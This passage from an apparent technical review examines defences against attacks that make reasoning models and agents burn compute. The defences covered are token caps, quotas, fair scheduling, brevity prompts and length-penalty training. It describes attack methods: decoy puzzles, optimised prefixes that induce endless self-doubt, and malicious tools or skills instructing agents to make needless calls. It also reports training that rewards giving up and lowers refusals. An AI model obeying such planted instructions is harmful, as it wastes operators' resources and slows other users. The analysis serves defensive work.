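L_gen = min(L_cap, K − L_in, L_stop),

where L_cap is the cap, K is the most tokens the model can process at once, L_in is the prompt length, and L_stop is the length at which the model would have stopped by itself. An attack raises L_stop, which makes no difference beyond the cap. For a 60-token puzzle, a cap of 32,768 tokens allows up to 546 generated tokens per token sent, and a cap of 4,096 allows 68.

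To estimate how this affects other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight A100 graphics cards. Each request occupied all eight cards, and requests ran one at a time in order of arrival. The ordinary traffic was 100 SimpleQA questions. The researchers replaced 1% to 10% of these with puzzles from their 256-token setting and repeated the test under four caps.

| Cap (tokens) | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Same, with 10% attacks | Fall | Attack's share of computing time at 1% attacks | At 5% | At 10% |
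|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 3.3% | 15.2% | 27.4% |
| 8,192 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 6.3% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 11.0% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| 32,768 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 64.3% |

When 10% of requests were attacks, the server completed 61% more honest requests under the lowest cap than under the highest. The figures imply that an attack request ran for about 21 seconds under the 4,096-token cap, and for 41, 71 and 81 seconds under the three higher caps. The last increase is small, probably because many of the responses to the puzzles ended before 32,768 tokens.

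When 1% of requests were attacks, the 20.7% share of computing time came from a single request out of 100. That request ran for roughly 21, 46, 93 and 165 seconds under the four caps, so it apparently reached all four. A puzzle of average length would have taken 10% to 14% of the computing time.

The results contain other noise. Without attacks, the server was slower under the 16,384-token cap than under the 32,768-token one, although a tighter cap should never slow down ordinary traffic. Under the highest cap, attacks took 64.3% of the time but honest throughput fell by only 49.8%. These figures should be equal on a server that runs one request at a time, but the honest requests in that run happened to be quicker, at about 5 seconds each instead of 7.

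The set-up is also simpler than a real service. Serving engines process many requests at once, so a long request takes up memory and slows the others but doesn't stop them. SimpleQA questions are also short, and if legitimate requests took 10 seconds on average instead of 5, the attack's share under the highest cap would fall to 47%. The simulation still shows that this share depends strongly on the cap, which would also be true on other servers.

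### What a low cap cuts off

Liu and colleagues consider low caps impractical because they truncate legitimate reasoning, and write that providers often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They did not measure how much accuracy a lower cap would cost, but their token counts give a minimum for the number of responses it would cut off. If responses average μ tokens and none can exceed L, the share of responses longer than a cap *c* is at least

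(μ − c) / (L − c).

The table applies this to the 30 AIME problems, for which L was 32,768.

| Cap (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | at least 49% | at least 65% | at least 30% |
| 8,192 | at least 40% | at least 60% | at least 18% |
| 16,384 | at least 11% | at least 39% | no minimum |

The true shares are probably higher, since they equal the minimum only if every response is exactly as long as one of the two limits. A response cut off during its reasoning contains no answer, so most of these cut-offs would be failures. The cap that best protected other users in the simulation would therefore make DeepSeek-R1 fail about half of its attempts at hard mathematics.

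Some commercial models show a wider gap between token use on hard problems and on attacks, which makes a cap more practical. GPT-5 averaged 2,190 reasoning tokens on AIME problems and 6,370 to 9,718 on the attack puzzles, depending on the puzzle setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2,375 and 5,334 to 7,961. On either model, a cap of 5,000 tokens would shorten the average attack without affecting the average AIME problem. DeepSeek-R1 has almost no such gap, because it reasons nearly as long on AIME problems as on the puzzles. The commercial AIME figures come from only three problems, because Liu and colleagues limited their tests on those services. Still, the results suggest that operators should base the cap on each model's own response lengths on hard questions.

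### Controls on a server with parallel requests

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a cap and several other controls on a server that handled requests in parallel. Their attack adds a short optimised prefix to an ordinary question, which makes the model begin with a phrase of doubt and keep reconsidering its answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on one A800 graphics card with vLLM.

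A request arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and one in ten was an attack. Two hundred accounts sent ordinary requests, while the attacker had 20 accounts and five network addresses.

| Control | Requests running | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
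| Rate limits per user | 16.4 | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Lower priority for suspect accounts | 15.6 | 27.0 ms | 56.3 |
| Early termination | 26.0 | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |
| Spending cap, one attack account | 13.2 | 33.3 ms | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, rotating accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 ms | 45.8 |
| Address blocking, one address | 7.4 | 36.8 ms | 60.1 |
| Address blocking, rotating addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 ms | 52.9 |

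The cap removed about three-quarters of the extra running requests and nearly 60% of the slowdown in generation. The only other control that did as well on running requests was a model judge that read finished reasoning traces and suspended accounts after three flags. The judge missed up to 65.6% of the attack traces. It also costs more to run than the cap and can suspend honest users by mistake.

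Queueing arithmetic explains the result for the cap. An attack arrived about every 30 seconds. At 71.3 tokens per second, an attack that reached the 8,192-token cap ran for 115 seconds, so about four were running at any time. Adding the 2.2 ordinary requests gives 6, close to the measured 6.2. Under the original limit of 16,384 tokens, the same estimate gives about 11 running requests, well below the measured 17.4. Response length therefore does not explain all of the congestion.

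Small differences in the table probably mean little, since address blocking with rotating addresses did worse than no defence. The load was also light. The attack raised the wait for the first token by 18 milliseconds, too little to notice, and the KV cache was only 17% full. The ranking might be different on a server near its limit, especially for controls that change the order of requests.

### Effort settings and thinking budgets

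An effort setting, typically low, medium or high, changes how long a model reasons on average but sets no maximum. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 with and without a decoy at different settings. The decoy raised the reasoning from 345 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort.

Low effort therefore halved the number of tokens a poisoned request used, but the decoy still made the reasoning 14 times longer, compared with 13 times at high effort. A poisoned request at low effort used six times as many tokens as a clean one at high effort.

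o1 is an old model by now, and newer evidence is thinner. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium effort, where their puzzles drew five to eight times as many reasoning tokens as SimpleQA questions. They tried no other setting, so their results do not show what a lower one would save. Neither test measured how many more hard problems a model gets wrong at low effort, which is the main cost of making it the default.

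Anthropic and Google let API customers set a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. Liu and colleagues set it to 32,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and allowed 64,000 output tokens in total. On the attack puzzles, Claude's reasoning averaged less than 8,000 tokens and Gemini's about 20,000, so the models would rarely have reached the limit.

These settings defend better against indirect attacks than against direct ones, in which the attacker is the user who sends the prompt. An application that summarises web pages can use low effort and a small budget for every request, because its users seldom need long reasoning. A decoy in a page can't change the setting. A direct attacker who can choose the effort level will choose the highest, so only the provider's maximum limits the compute used.

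### Asking for brevity

An operator can also prompt the model to be concise. Miao and colleagues tested two such prompts, CCoT and CoD (Chain of Draft), against their attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. CoD shortened the responses more. The table shows average response lengths, with accuracy in brackets, on three sets of mathematics questions.

| Condition | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | MathQA (multiple choice) |
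|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 (99.4%) | 1,271 (92.5%) | 411 (52.3%) |
| Attack | 13,346 (70.4%) | 9,578 (16.4%) | 7,429 (27.3%) |
| Attack with CCoT | 7,809 (25.3%) | 8,281 (6.8%) | 3,913 (15.2%) |
| Attack with CoD | 5,088 (34.6%) | 4,819 (7.3%) | 3,331 (24.5%) |

CoD shortened responses under attack by 50% to 62%, but they were still 4 to 12 times as long as responses without an attack. Accuracy also fell, which matters only when the attacker has tampered with an innocent user's request.

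Miao and colleagues did not report how the prompts affect clean requests. The closest evidence is their test with an older, much weaker attack that left accuracy on GSM8K at 96.7%. In that test, CoD lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on each set of questions, and CCoT lowered it by 7 to 8. A loss of that size on ordinary traffic would be hard to justify for a defence that attacks can largely overcome.

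Sampling settings also affect response length. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of each token, and raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 cut the average attack response on GSM8K from 13,346 to 8,356 tokens. Accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 70.4% to 74.4%. Miao and colleagues suggest that randomness sometimes lets the model stop questioning its own reasoning. However, they had optimised the attack at 0.6, and an attacker could optimise it for a higher temperature.

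### Reputation scores and early stopping

A fixed cap applies equally to new accounts and repeat offenders. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses what it learns from each account's past requests to order the queue and shorten responses.

When a request finishes, PD3F compares its resource use with that of known benign requests. A consumption index measures how heavy the request was:

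I_c = ‖(T, G, L_out)‖ / ‖(T_b, G_b, L_b)‖,

where T is the running time, G the peak use of the graphics processor and L_out the output length, and the lower line holds the benign averages. The formula combines seconds, percentages and token counts as plain numbers. Unless the operator rescales them, the token count dominates for long responses, and the index is roughly the output length divided by the average. A second index measures whether running time, memory, prompt length and output length stand in the same proportions as in benign requests.

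Each account starts with the same score. After each request, the score rises if both indices are normal, falls a little if only one is, and falls in proportion to I_c if neither is. In each round, the server runs requests from the accounts with the highest scores. Accounts that have waited a long time regain some of their score.

The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the account's next response:

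L_u = L_min + (S_u / S_ini)(L_max − L_min),

where S_u is the current score, S_ini the starting score, L_max the server's own cap, and L_min twice the average benign length. If the cap is 16,384 tokens and benign responses average 1,000, an account at its starting score gets the full 16,384, and one at half that score gets 9,192. Past the limit, PD3F makes the token that ends the response more likely at each step, particularly if the text has become repetitive.

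Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six ordinary language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, against three older attacks. It usually completed more than four times as many benign requests per unit of time as serving requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as round-robin scheduling, in which accounts take turns. A good part of the gain therefore seems to come from taking turns, which needs no scores.

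In tests with a higher share of attacks, the scheduler alone raised benign throughput by more than 80% on average, and early stopping cut total processing time by about half. Without an attack, PD3F made little difference on most models, but it cut throughput on the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38. The paper still describes performance without attacks as comparable.

The older attacks are also easier to distinguish from legitimate requests by resource use than puzzles are. Contest problems and ReasoningBomb puzzles both combine a short prompt with a very long response, so PD3F would probably lower the score of a student who sends several contest problems as well as an attacker's. An attacker who opens a new account gets at least one full-length run, because the score changes only after a request ends.

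Miao and colleagues tested PD3F against their own attack on a reasoning model. It shortened responses by 39% to 50%, somewhat less than CoD did, but preserved more accuracy on GSM8K (55.9% compared with 34.6%). PD3F was designed and tested as a way to end the whole response. On a reasoning model, it would make more sense to raise the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning trace, because the model would then still write an answer. Neither paper tested this.

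Early termination did worst in the server test. Miao and colleagues aborted requests that had grown too long or contained too many words of self-doubt, and the number of running requests rose from 17.4 to 26.0. They attribute the rise to later attack requests using up the freed capacity. That is hard to accept, because requests arrived at a fixed rate, so ending some sooner should leave fewer running. A fault in the set-up or automatic retries of aborted requests seems more likely, which makes the result a weak reason to reject early termination in general.

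### Quotas and fair shares

According to Liu and colleagues, subscription plans mostly limit the number of requests, which suits an attacker who sends few requests that each use a lot of compute. A token quota tracks compute use more directly. At the average response lengths across all ten models, an account with 500,000 tokens a day could get answers to about 42 AIME problems or 29 of the 128-token puzzles. An attacker with *m* accounts could then use at most *m* times the quota, however well the puzzles worked.

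The limits in the *Chatter Attack* test appeared ineffective because the attack stayed well within them. Each account could send 20 requests and use 10,000 tokens a minute. The attacker sent about two requests a minute in total from 20 accounts, or one per account every ten minutes. At 60 tokens per second, one response uses only 3,600 tokens a minute. An hourly or daily quota would have been a better measure of the attack's usage than a per-minute one.

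The spending cap had a similar weakness. It allowed each account $5, or about 100,000 output tokens, so the 20 accounts together had two million tokens, more than the 1.6 million that the roughly 100 attacks in the test could use at most. With one attack account, the cap should have stopped the attack after six or seven full-length responses, so the reported 13.2 running requests is surprisingly high.

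Address blocking used a lower threshold, blocking an address for ten minutes after three outputs in a row above 5,000 tokens. This worked well until the attacker changed addresses. The same rule would also block a student after three contest problems, since answers to AIME problems average more than 10,000 tokens.

Fair scheduling avoids this harm because it delays heavy users only when others are waiting. What the scheduler divides equally makes a large difference. Suppose 200 honest accounts and 20 attack accounts all have requests waiting, and that an honest request takes 5 seconds and an attack 81, as in the simulation with the highest cap. If every account gets one request in turn, the attack's share of computing time is

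20 × 81 / (20 × 81 + 200 × 5) = 62%.

If every account gets equal computing time instead, the share is 20/220, or 9%. An honest user with a hard problem may wait longer on a busy server but still gets the whole answer.

The 9% figure is a calculation, and neither Miao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a scheduler on long reasoning traces. The server would have to pause long requests and either store each one's KV cache, which can take several gigabytes, or discard it and run prefill again when the request resumes.

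In the closest test, Miao and colleagues gave accounts priority according to their age, past output lengths and violations. This removed about three-quarters of the extra time to the first token, but generation stayed slow because the attack requests continued to run alongside the others. The researchers judge priority ineffective because 15.6 requests were still running, although its purpose is to shorten other users' waits.

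Scheduling does little to reduce the provider's bill. When the server has spare capacity, attack requests still run to completion, and only a cap or quota reduces the compute they use. An operator worried about both cost and delay needs a quota as well as a fair scheduler.

### Agents that make many calls

A cap on each request doesn't limit the total tokens a task uses if the agent can make any number of requests. With a cap of *M* tokens and *n* requests, the agent can generate up to *nM* tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits this. A malicious tool keeps responding to the agent's calls with a progress message containing an instruction to call again with a long argument, and it returns the real result only at the end.

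The experiments covered six models in a simulated agent, with each generation capped at 16,384 tokens. Under attack, the agents averaged 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per query, up to 658 times as many as with the honest tool. A decoy problem in the user's prompt, which affects only one generation, led to at most 13,053 tokens. In 76% to 96% of attacked queries, the agent made the long chain of calls and still reached a correct result, so users would have had little reason to complain. Other work on the same server slowed by about half.

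Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting the total tokens and tool calls in a session. Even under tight limits, the attack still succeeded on most models, meaning that the agent made the unnecessary calls and finished its task. The attack used as much of the allowance as it could. The limits did bound the tokens and tool calls used, but a cap can do no more than that.

Which tokens a session limit counts matters as much as how high the limit is. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack in OpenClaw, an agent program used with commercial models. They put malicious instructions in a skill, an add-on that tells the agent how to do a task. The instructions called for a long sequence of numbers at every step, but the agents often wrote a short script to produce it. Even in the most expensive session, the model generated only 5,333 tokens, too few to reach an output cap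 of 8,192.

Most of the cost came from input tokens, because the agent resends its history at every step. The extra steps increased input tokens by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost of a request rose from $0.19 to $1.01 at list prices, and output made up only about 8% of the $1.01. These costs are upper bounds because providers charge less for cached input, and 95% of the input in that session was cached. This is one of the few attacks where prefix caching saves a substantial amount.

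A session budget should therefore count input and output tokens, each weighted by its price. Even then, it would be hard to set the budget low enough to stop attacks without interrupting ordinary work, because the most expensive attack session used about 310,000 input tokens, fewer than the 390,000 in the earlier example of an ordinary 20-step agent. A separate budget for each skill could be much tighter. The skill that Dong and colleagues built returned news headlines, and in one of its heaviest runs the agent made six more tool calls than for a normal request. A limit of three calls for that skill would have stopped that run early without restricting the agent's other work.

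## Training models to reason more briefly and what it costs in accuracy

A provider can also train the model to reach its answers with fewer reasoning tokens. Researchers developed this training to make ordinary requests cheaper. On standard mathematics tests, it often removes a quarter to two-thirds of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, but the losses can be much larger on the hardest problems. No published study appears to have tested the same model on attack prompts before and after such training, so its value as a defence is an inference.

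### Two ways to train for brevity

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on short, correct reasoning. The model answers each problem several times, and the trainer then teaches it to imitate its shortest correct response. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with 13,000 competition problems and eight attempts at each. Across seven sets of questions, responses became 9% shorter on average and accuracy barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.7%. The reduction in length is probably small because the model's shortest attempts are not much shorter than its usual ones.

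Reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning further. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In length-penalty training, the score depends on length as well as correctness. One typical reward, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested among others, is

r = c − wℓ/L,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is the most tokens allowed, and the weight *w* is 0.3.

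A variant lets the operator choose the reasoning length after training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to answer correctly within a token limit stated in the prompt. Developers have used the method on at least one large model, HyperCLOVA X THINK. They added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to each training problem, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

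### When the penalty rewards giving up

Suppose *L* is 8,000 tokens and the model writes three responses to the same problem.

| Response | Reward with w = 0.3 | Reward with w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.925 | 0.625 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.775 | −0.125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.0075 | −0.0375 |

At the lower weight, both correct responses score far above the wrong one. For these lengths, the short wrong response outscores the long correct one whenever *w* is above 1.38, as it is at the higher weight.

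Even with a low weight, giving up can earn a higher average reward, because the model can't predict for certain whether its reasoning will succeed. Let *p* be the chance that 6,000 tokens of reasoning produce the right answer, and *p₀* the chance that a 200-token guess does. With *w* at 0.3, the average rewards are *p* − 0.225 and *p₀* − 0.0075. Guessing scores better unless the long reasoning raises the chance of success by about 22 percentage points or more. A model that solves a problem one time in five by reasoning and never by guessing would therefore earn a higher average reward by guessing.

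*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes a small example of a length penalty favouring shorter but less accurate responses. The training reward for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, subtracted 0.005 for every token generated. After 50 training steps, the average response to a school mathematics problem had fallen from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Calculated from these figures, the average reward still rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

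Many newer rewards avoid this by giving a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, for example

r = c(1 + α(1 − ℓ/L)).

With α at 0.3, the average reward on the problem that the model solves one time in five is now 0.215 for reasoning and zero for guessing. The reward still favours brevity on problems the model can solve either way.

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward formulas on Qwen3-1.7B. With the first, accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 86.8% after 400 steps, while responses became 41% shorter. By step 1,200, responses were 90% shorter, accuracy was 68.0%, and the model solved none of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. Training collapsed in this way in all eight cases where the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length, and in one of the six others.

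They trace the collapse to GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these studies use. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If every response in a group is wrong, only the length penalty distinguishes them. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-strength signal. Two wrong answers of 200 and 6,000 tokens get values of +1 and −1 whether the penalty's weight is 0.3 or 0.001, so the model learns to give wrong answers in fewer tokens.

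Part of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Three of the runs varied the weight on wrong answers, but the published formula penalises *short* wrong answers most. Either the formula has a sign error or those runs collapsed for another reason. One of the two runs without any length term for wrong answers also collapsed. The risk of collapse is well supported, at least for this small model, but its cause is less certain.

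Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER, which gives a bonus only to correct answers and reduces it when accuracy starts to fall. In their test, ACOER kept MATH-500 accuracy at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens.

### Easy and hard problems

The table shows how much several methods shortened responses and how accuracy changed. The Qwen3 models were tested on AIME problems from 2025, and the other models on AIME problems from 2024.

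| Training | Model | MATH: tokens (accuracy) | AIME: tokens (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, shortest correct traces | Qwen3-8B | −11% (93.6 → 94.0%) | −8% (68.5 → 66.1%) |
| Penalty after first correct answer | Qwen3-8B | −36% (93.6 → 94.0%) | −25% (68.5 → 63.9%) |
| Cutoff at 8,000, then 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | −44% (93.6 → 93.4%) | −38% (68.5 → 55.5%) |
| Penalty relative to the group's lengths | Qwen3-8B | −64% (93.6 → 92.2%) | −57% (68.5 → 50.2%) |
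| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | −62% (88.8 → 88.4%) | −33% (30.0 → 36.7%) |
| AdaptThink | DeepSeek-R1-7B | −50% (93.6 → 91.4%) | −23% (55.4 → 53.1%) |
| DLER | DeepSeek-R1-7B | −59% (93.6 → 94.2%) | −76% (55.4 → 55.6%) |
| DLER | Nemotron-8B | −40% (95.4 → 95.0%) | −61% (66.4 → 63.5%) |

The Qwen3-8B results come from *Correct, Concise and Complete*, which trained one model in several ways on the same data. The length penalty relative to the group lowered average accuracy over seven sets of questions by 5 percentage points, but the loss varied widely between sets. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the 2025 AIME and by 1.4 points on MATH-500. It did not fall on commonsense questions, where the model used half as many tokens. An operator who tested only easy questions would therefore miss the large loss on harder ones.

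The cutoff method, ThinkPrune, gives no credit to a response that runs past a limit, which the trainer lowers in stages. It also did most of its damage on the AIME. The paper's own method did less. It penalises only the share of the trace that comes after the first correct answer:

(total tokens − tokens up to the first correct answer) / total tokens.

A 6,000-token trace that first reaches the right answer at token 4,500 therefore loses 0.25 of its reward. The penalty does not apply to wrong answers, however long, or to corrections of earlier mistakes. On one AIME problem, the original model checked a correct answer seven times, while a version fine-tuned on traces without closing summaries and then trained with this penalty stopped as soon as it reached the answer.

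Even this method lost 4.6 points on the 2025 AIME, although average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On the larger Qwen3-32B, it shortened the average response by 41%, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.1%. ACOER also lost more accuracy on harder problems within a single benchmark, MATH-500. On the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale, responses became 79% shorter with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest fifth, they became 53% shorter and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

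### Why some studies find no loss

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can be trained to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 competition problems and gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the average response shrank from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose on all five. The average wait for an AIME answer on one H100 graphics card fell from 93 to 24 seconds.

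This reward is as crude as ThinkPrune's cutoff, and Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the better results to changes in the optimisation. At the start of training, for about half of the prompts, every response received no reward, mostly because the responses ran over the limit. They replaced these prompts, and those the model always solved, with others. They also normalised rewards over the whole batch rather than within each small group. A third change let the model keep learning from rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With these changes, more elaborate penalties only traded length against accuracy, with no overall improvement.

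The effect on accuracy also depends on the starting model. On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B's wrong responses averaged 736 reasoning steps and its correct ones 245, so training could remove much of its failed reasoning without losing correct answers. DLER cut the wrong responses to 131 steps and the correct ones to 108. The same recipe lowered the AIME score of Nemotron-8B, a stronger model with shorter responses, by 2.9 points. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that public training problems are too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, at 70% strength. Responses were then 46% shorter than the original model's, instead of 54%.

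The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy explains much of the disagreement. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes accuracy as rising with reasoning length and then levelling off. Tokens beyond that point use more compute without adding correct answers, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists cases where redundant reasoning makes answers worse. Below some minimum length, accuracy "collapses sharply", according to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025). This minimum is longer for harder problems, so a reduction that removes only repetition on MATH-500 can remove necessary steps on the AIME.

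Methods that choose what to remove should therefore do better than a penalty on total length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer and penalises the least useful steps most. It reports 56% shorter reasoning and 4.3% higher accuracy than the original model. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) uses no length penalty and instead trains the model to solve several problems within a shared token budget.

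Some reported accuracy gains may have little to do with better reasoning. Lee and colleagues allowed at most 16,384 tokens per test response, and their original model averaged 13,298 on the 2025 AIME. It probably ran out of tokens on many problems, so a shorter trace could raise accuracy just by letting the model finish. ACOER's gain on that exam was also two problems out of 30.

Extra training can improve a model and shorten its responses even without a length penalty. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only correctness, responses to MATH-500 became 26% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The main DLER results compare the trained model with the original, so they don't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the extra training on 40,000 problems.

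### Costs outside mathematics

Nearly all of this training uses mathematics, because a program can check the answers, but its effects carry over to other subjects. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, the penalty after the first correct answer shortened responses to graduate science questions by 24% and to programming problems by 11%. Science accuracy stayed at 55.5%, and programming accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.7%. The penalty relative to the group's lengths shortened responses more, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in science and 3.7 in programming.

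Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, studied behaviour that accuracy tests miss. They compared models trained to reason more briefly with the original models on direct requests for harmful content, harmful tasks for agents, questions in 29 languages, and questions that the supplied text can't answer. For the unanswerable questions, the table shows how often the model recognised that there was no answer.

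| Model | Refused harmful requests | Completed harmful agent tasks | Multilingual accuracy | Recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| With L1 training | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| With preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.2% | not reported | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| With O1-Pruner | 54.2% | not reported | 69.0% | 73.0% |
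| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% | not reported | 26.2% | 51.0% |
| With L1 training | 20.3% | not reported | 25.7% | 34.6% |

L1 and O1-Pruner, another reinforcement-learning method, each cut refusals by 10 percentage points on the two larger models, while multilingual accuracy and the recognition of unanswerable questions improved. The refusal test used 400 harmful requests, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. With L1, Qwen3-8B also completed more of the harmful agent tasks, but that rise could be chance because the test has only 176 variants of 44 tasks. On the smallest model, L1 barely changed refusals but made the model much more likely to answer a question that has no answer.

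Refusals may have fallen for some reason other than the shorter traces, since L1's responses to the harmful requests were only 19% shorter than the original model's. Zeng and colleagues suggest that further training can overwrite some of the model's earlier safety training, which would explain why refusals changed so much when length changed so little. They also suggest that the model needs to reason at enough length to notice the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives the second idea some support. On requests whose harm emerges only when the model combines scattered parts of a long text, the share of safe responses rose from 27% at low reasoning effort to 80% at high effort, with no retraining.

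The loss isn't inevitable. Zeng and colleagues ran the preference training in the table on pairs of responses in which the shorter one was also better. Refusals fell by 3.8 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and reasoning on two mathematics sets became 19% shorter. The same training raised refusals in two other models.

There is less evidence on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters here because a model that stops early has to judge whether its answer is already right. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO and similar algorithms make calibration worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning for correctness alone also worsened calibration on kinds of questions outside the training data. Neither result concerns length penalties, but most length-penalty training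 uses the same algorithms and probably shares the problem. Ordinary tool use is another gap in the evidence, because Zeng and colleagues tested agents only on harmful tasks.

### What to expect on attack prompts

Two groups of attack researchers have pointed to shorter reasoning as a possible defence without testing it. Wang and colleagues, whose attack removes or mixes up the premises of ordinary problems, recommend rewarding compact reasoning. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most existing methods against overthinking aim at efficiency on benign prompts and only indirectly reduce the resources that attacks consume.

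Some of the commercial models in earlier attack tests may have been trained with a length penalty, but companies don't publish all their methods, so this is uncertain. Even if they were, the results can't show whether the penalty helped without a comparison to the same models trained without it.

Training probably shortens reasoning less on attack prompts than on ordinary ones. The rewards that best protect accuracy put little or no pressure on length for problems the model fails to solve, which include puzzles built to keep it searching for an answer. ACOER gives no bonus to wrong answers, and the penalty in *Correct, Concise and Complete* begins only after a correct answer appears. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes a length penalty that applies only to problems the model already solves most of the time. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) shortens reasoning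 on trivial questions and protects it on hard ones.

Training for brevity can fail to shorten reasoning even on ordinary hard problems. Zeng and colleagues' preference training shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on easier mathematics but lengthened it by 4.5% on the 2024 AIME and 6.7% on the 2025 AIME.

In the DLER results, however, wrong responses on the AIME became 82% shorter, measured in steps, even though the reward was zero for wrong answers of any length. Training on problems the model could solve evidently also shortened its reasoning on those it couldn't. *Correct, Concise and Complete* also reports shorter wrong answers after training, although its penalty never applied to them. These results are the closest available evidence on attack prompts, but the AIME problems all have solutions and weren't designed to prolong reasoning.

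Training for shorter reasoning may affect repetitive loops differently from long but varied reasoning. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, 22% to 56% of the responses to attacks ended in a loop, depending on the model. A model that has learned to check its work less often might enter fewer loops, but once it repeats the same text, only a stopping mechanism or the token cap ends the response.

The possible savings therefore vary widely. Responses to the 128-token ReasoningBomb puzzles average 17,096 tokens. If training shortened them by 25%, as the penalty after the first correct answer did on the AIME, the average would fall to about 12,800. DLER's 76% reduction would bring it to about 4,200.

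Shortening can lower the bill and still leave the attack with a larger share of it. In the server simulation with a 32,768-token cap, attacks took 64.3% of the computing time. Suppose training cut the time for honest requests by 60% and for attacks by 30%. Total computing time would fall by 41%, but the attack's share would rise to

(0.7 × 64.3) / (0.7 × 64.3 + 0.4 × 35.7) = 76%.

The provider would save money, and honest users would wait less. But each attack prompt would take more compute relative to an ordinary request, so an attacker could fill the freed capacity with fewer prompts than the provider might expect.

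Length training looks most useful with a low token cap, because the cap then cuts off less of the reasoning on legitimate requests. Before DLER training, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 13,241 tokens on the 2024 AIME with a limit of about 32,000, so a cap of 4,096 would have cut off at least a third of its responses. After training, it averaged 3,230 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested the trained models with hard cutoffs at 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. Under these cutoffs, the models solved more AIME and Olympiad problems than the original models and two other length-trained ones. A provider with such a model could lower its cap to about 4,000 tokens, close to the cap that best protected other users in the server simulation, and lose far fewer correct answers than it would with the original model.

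## Whether shorter reasoning can be confined to attack prompts

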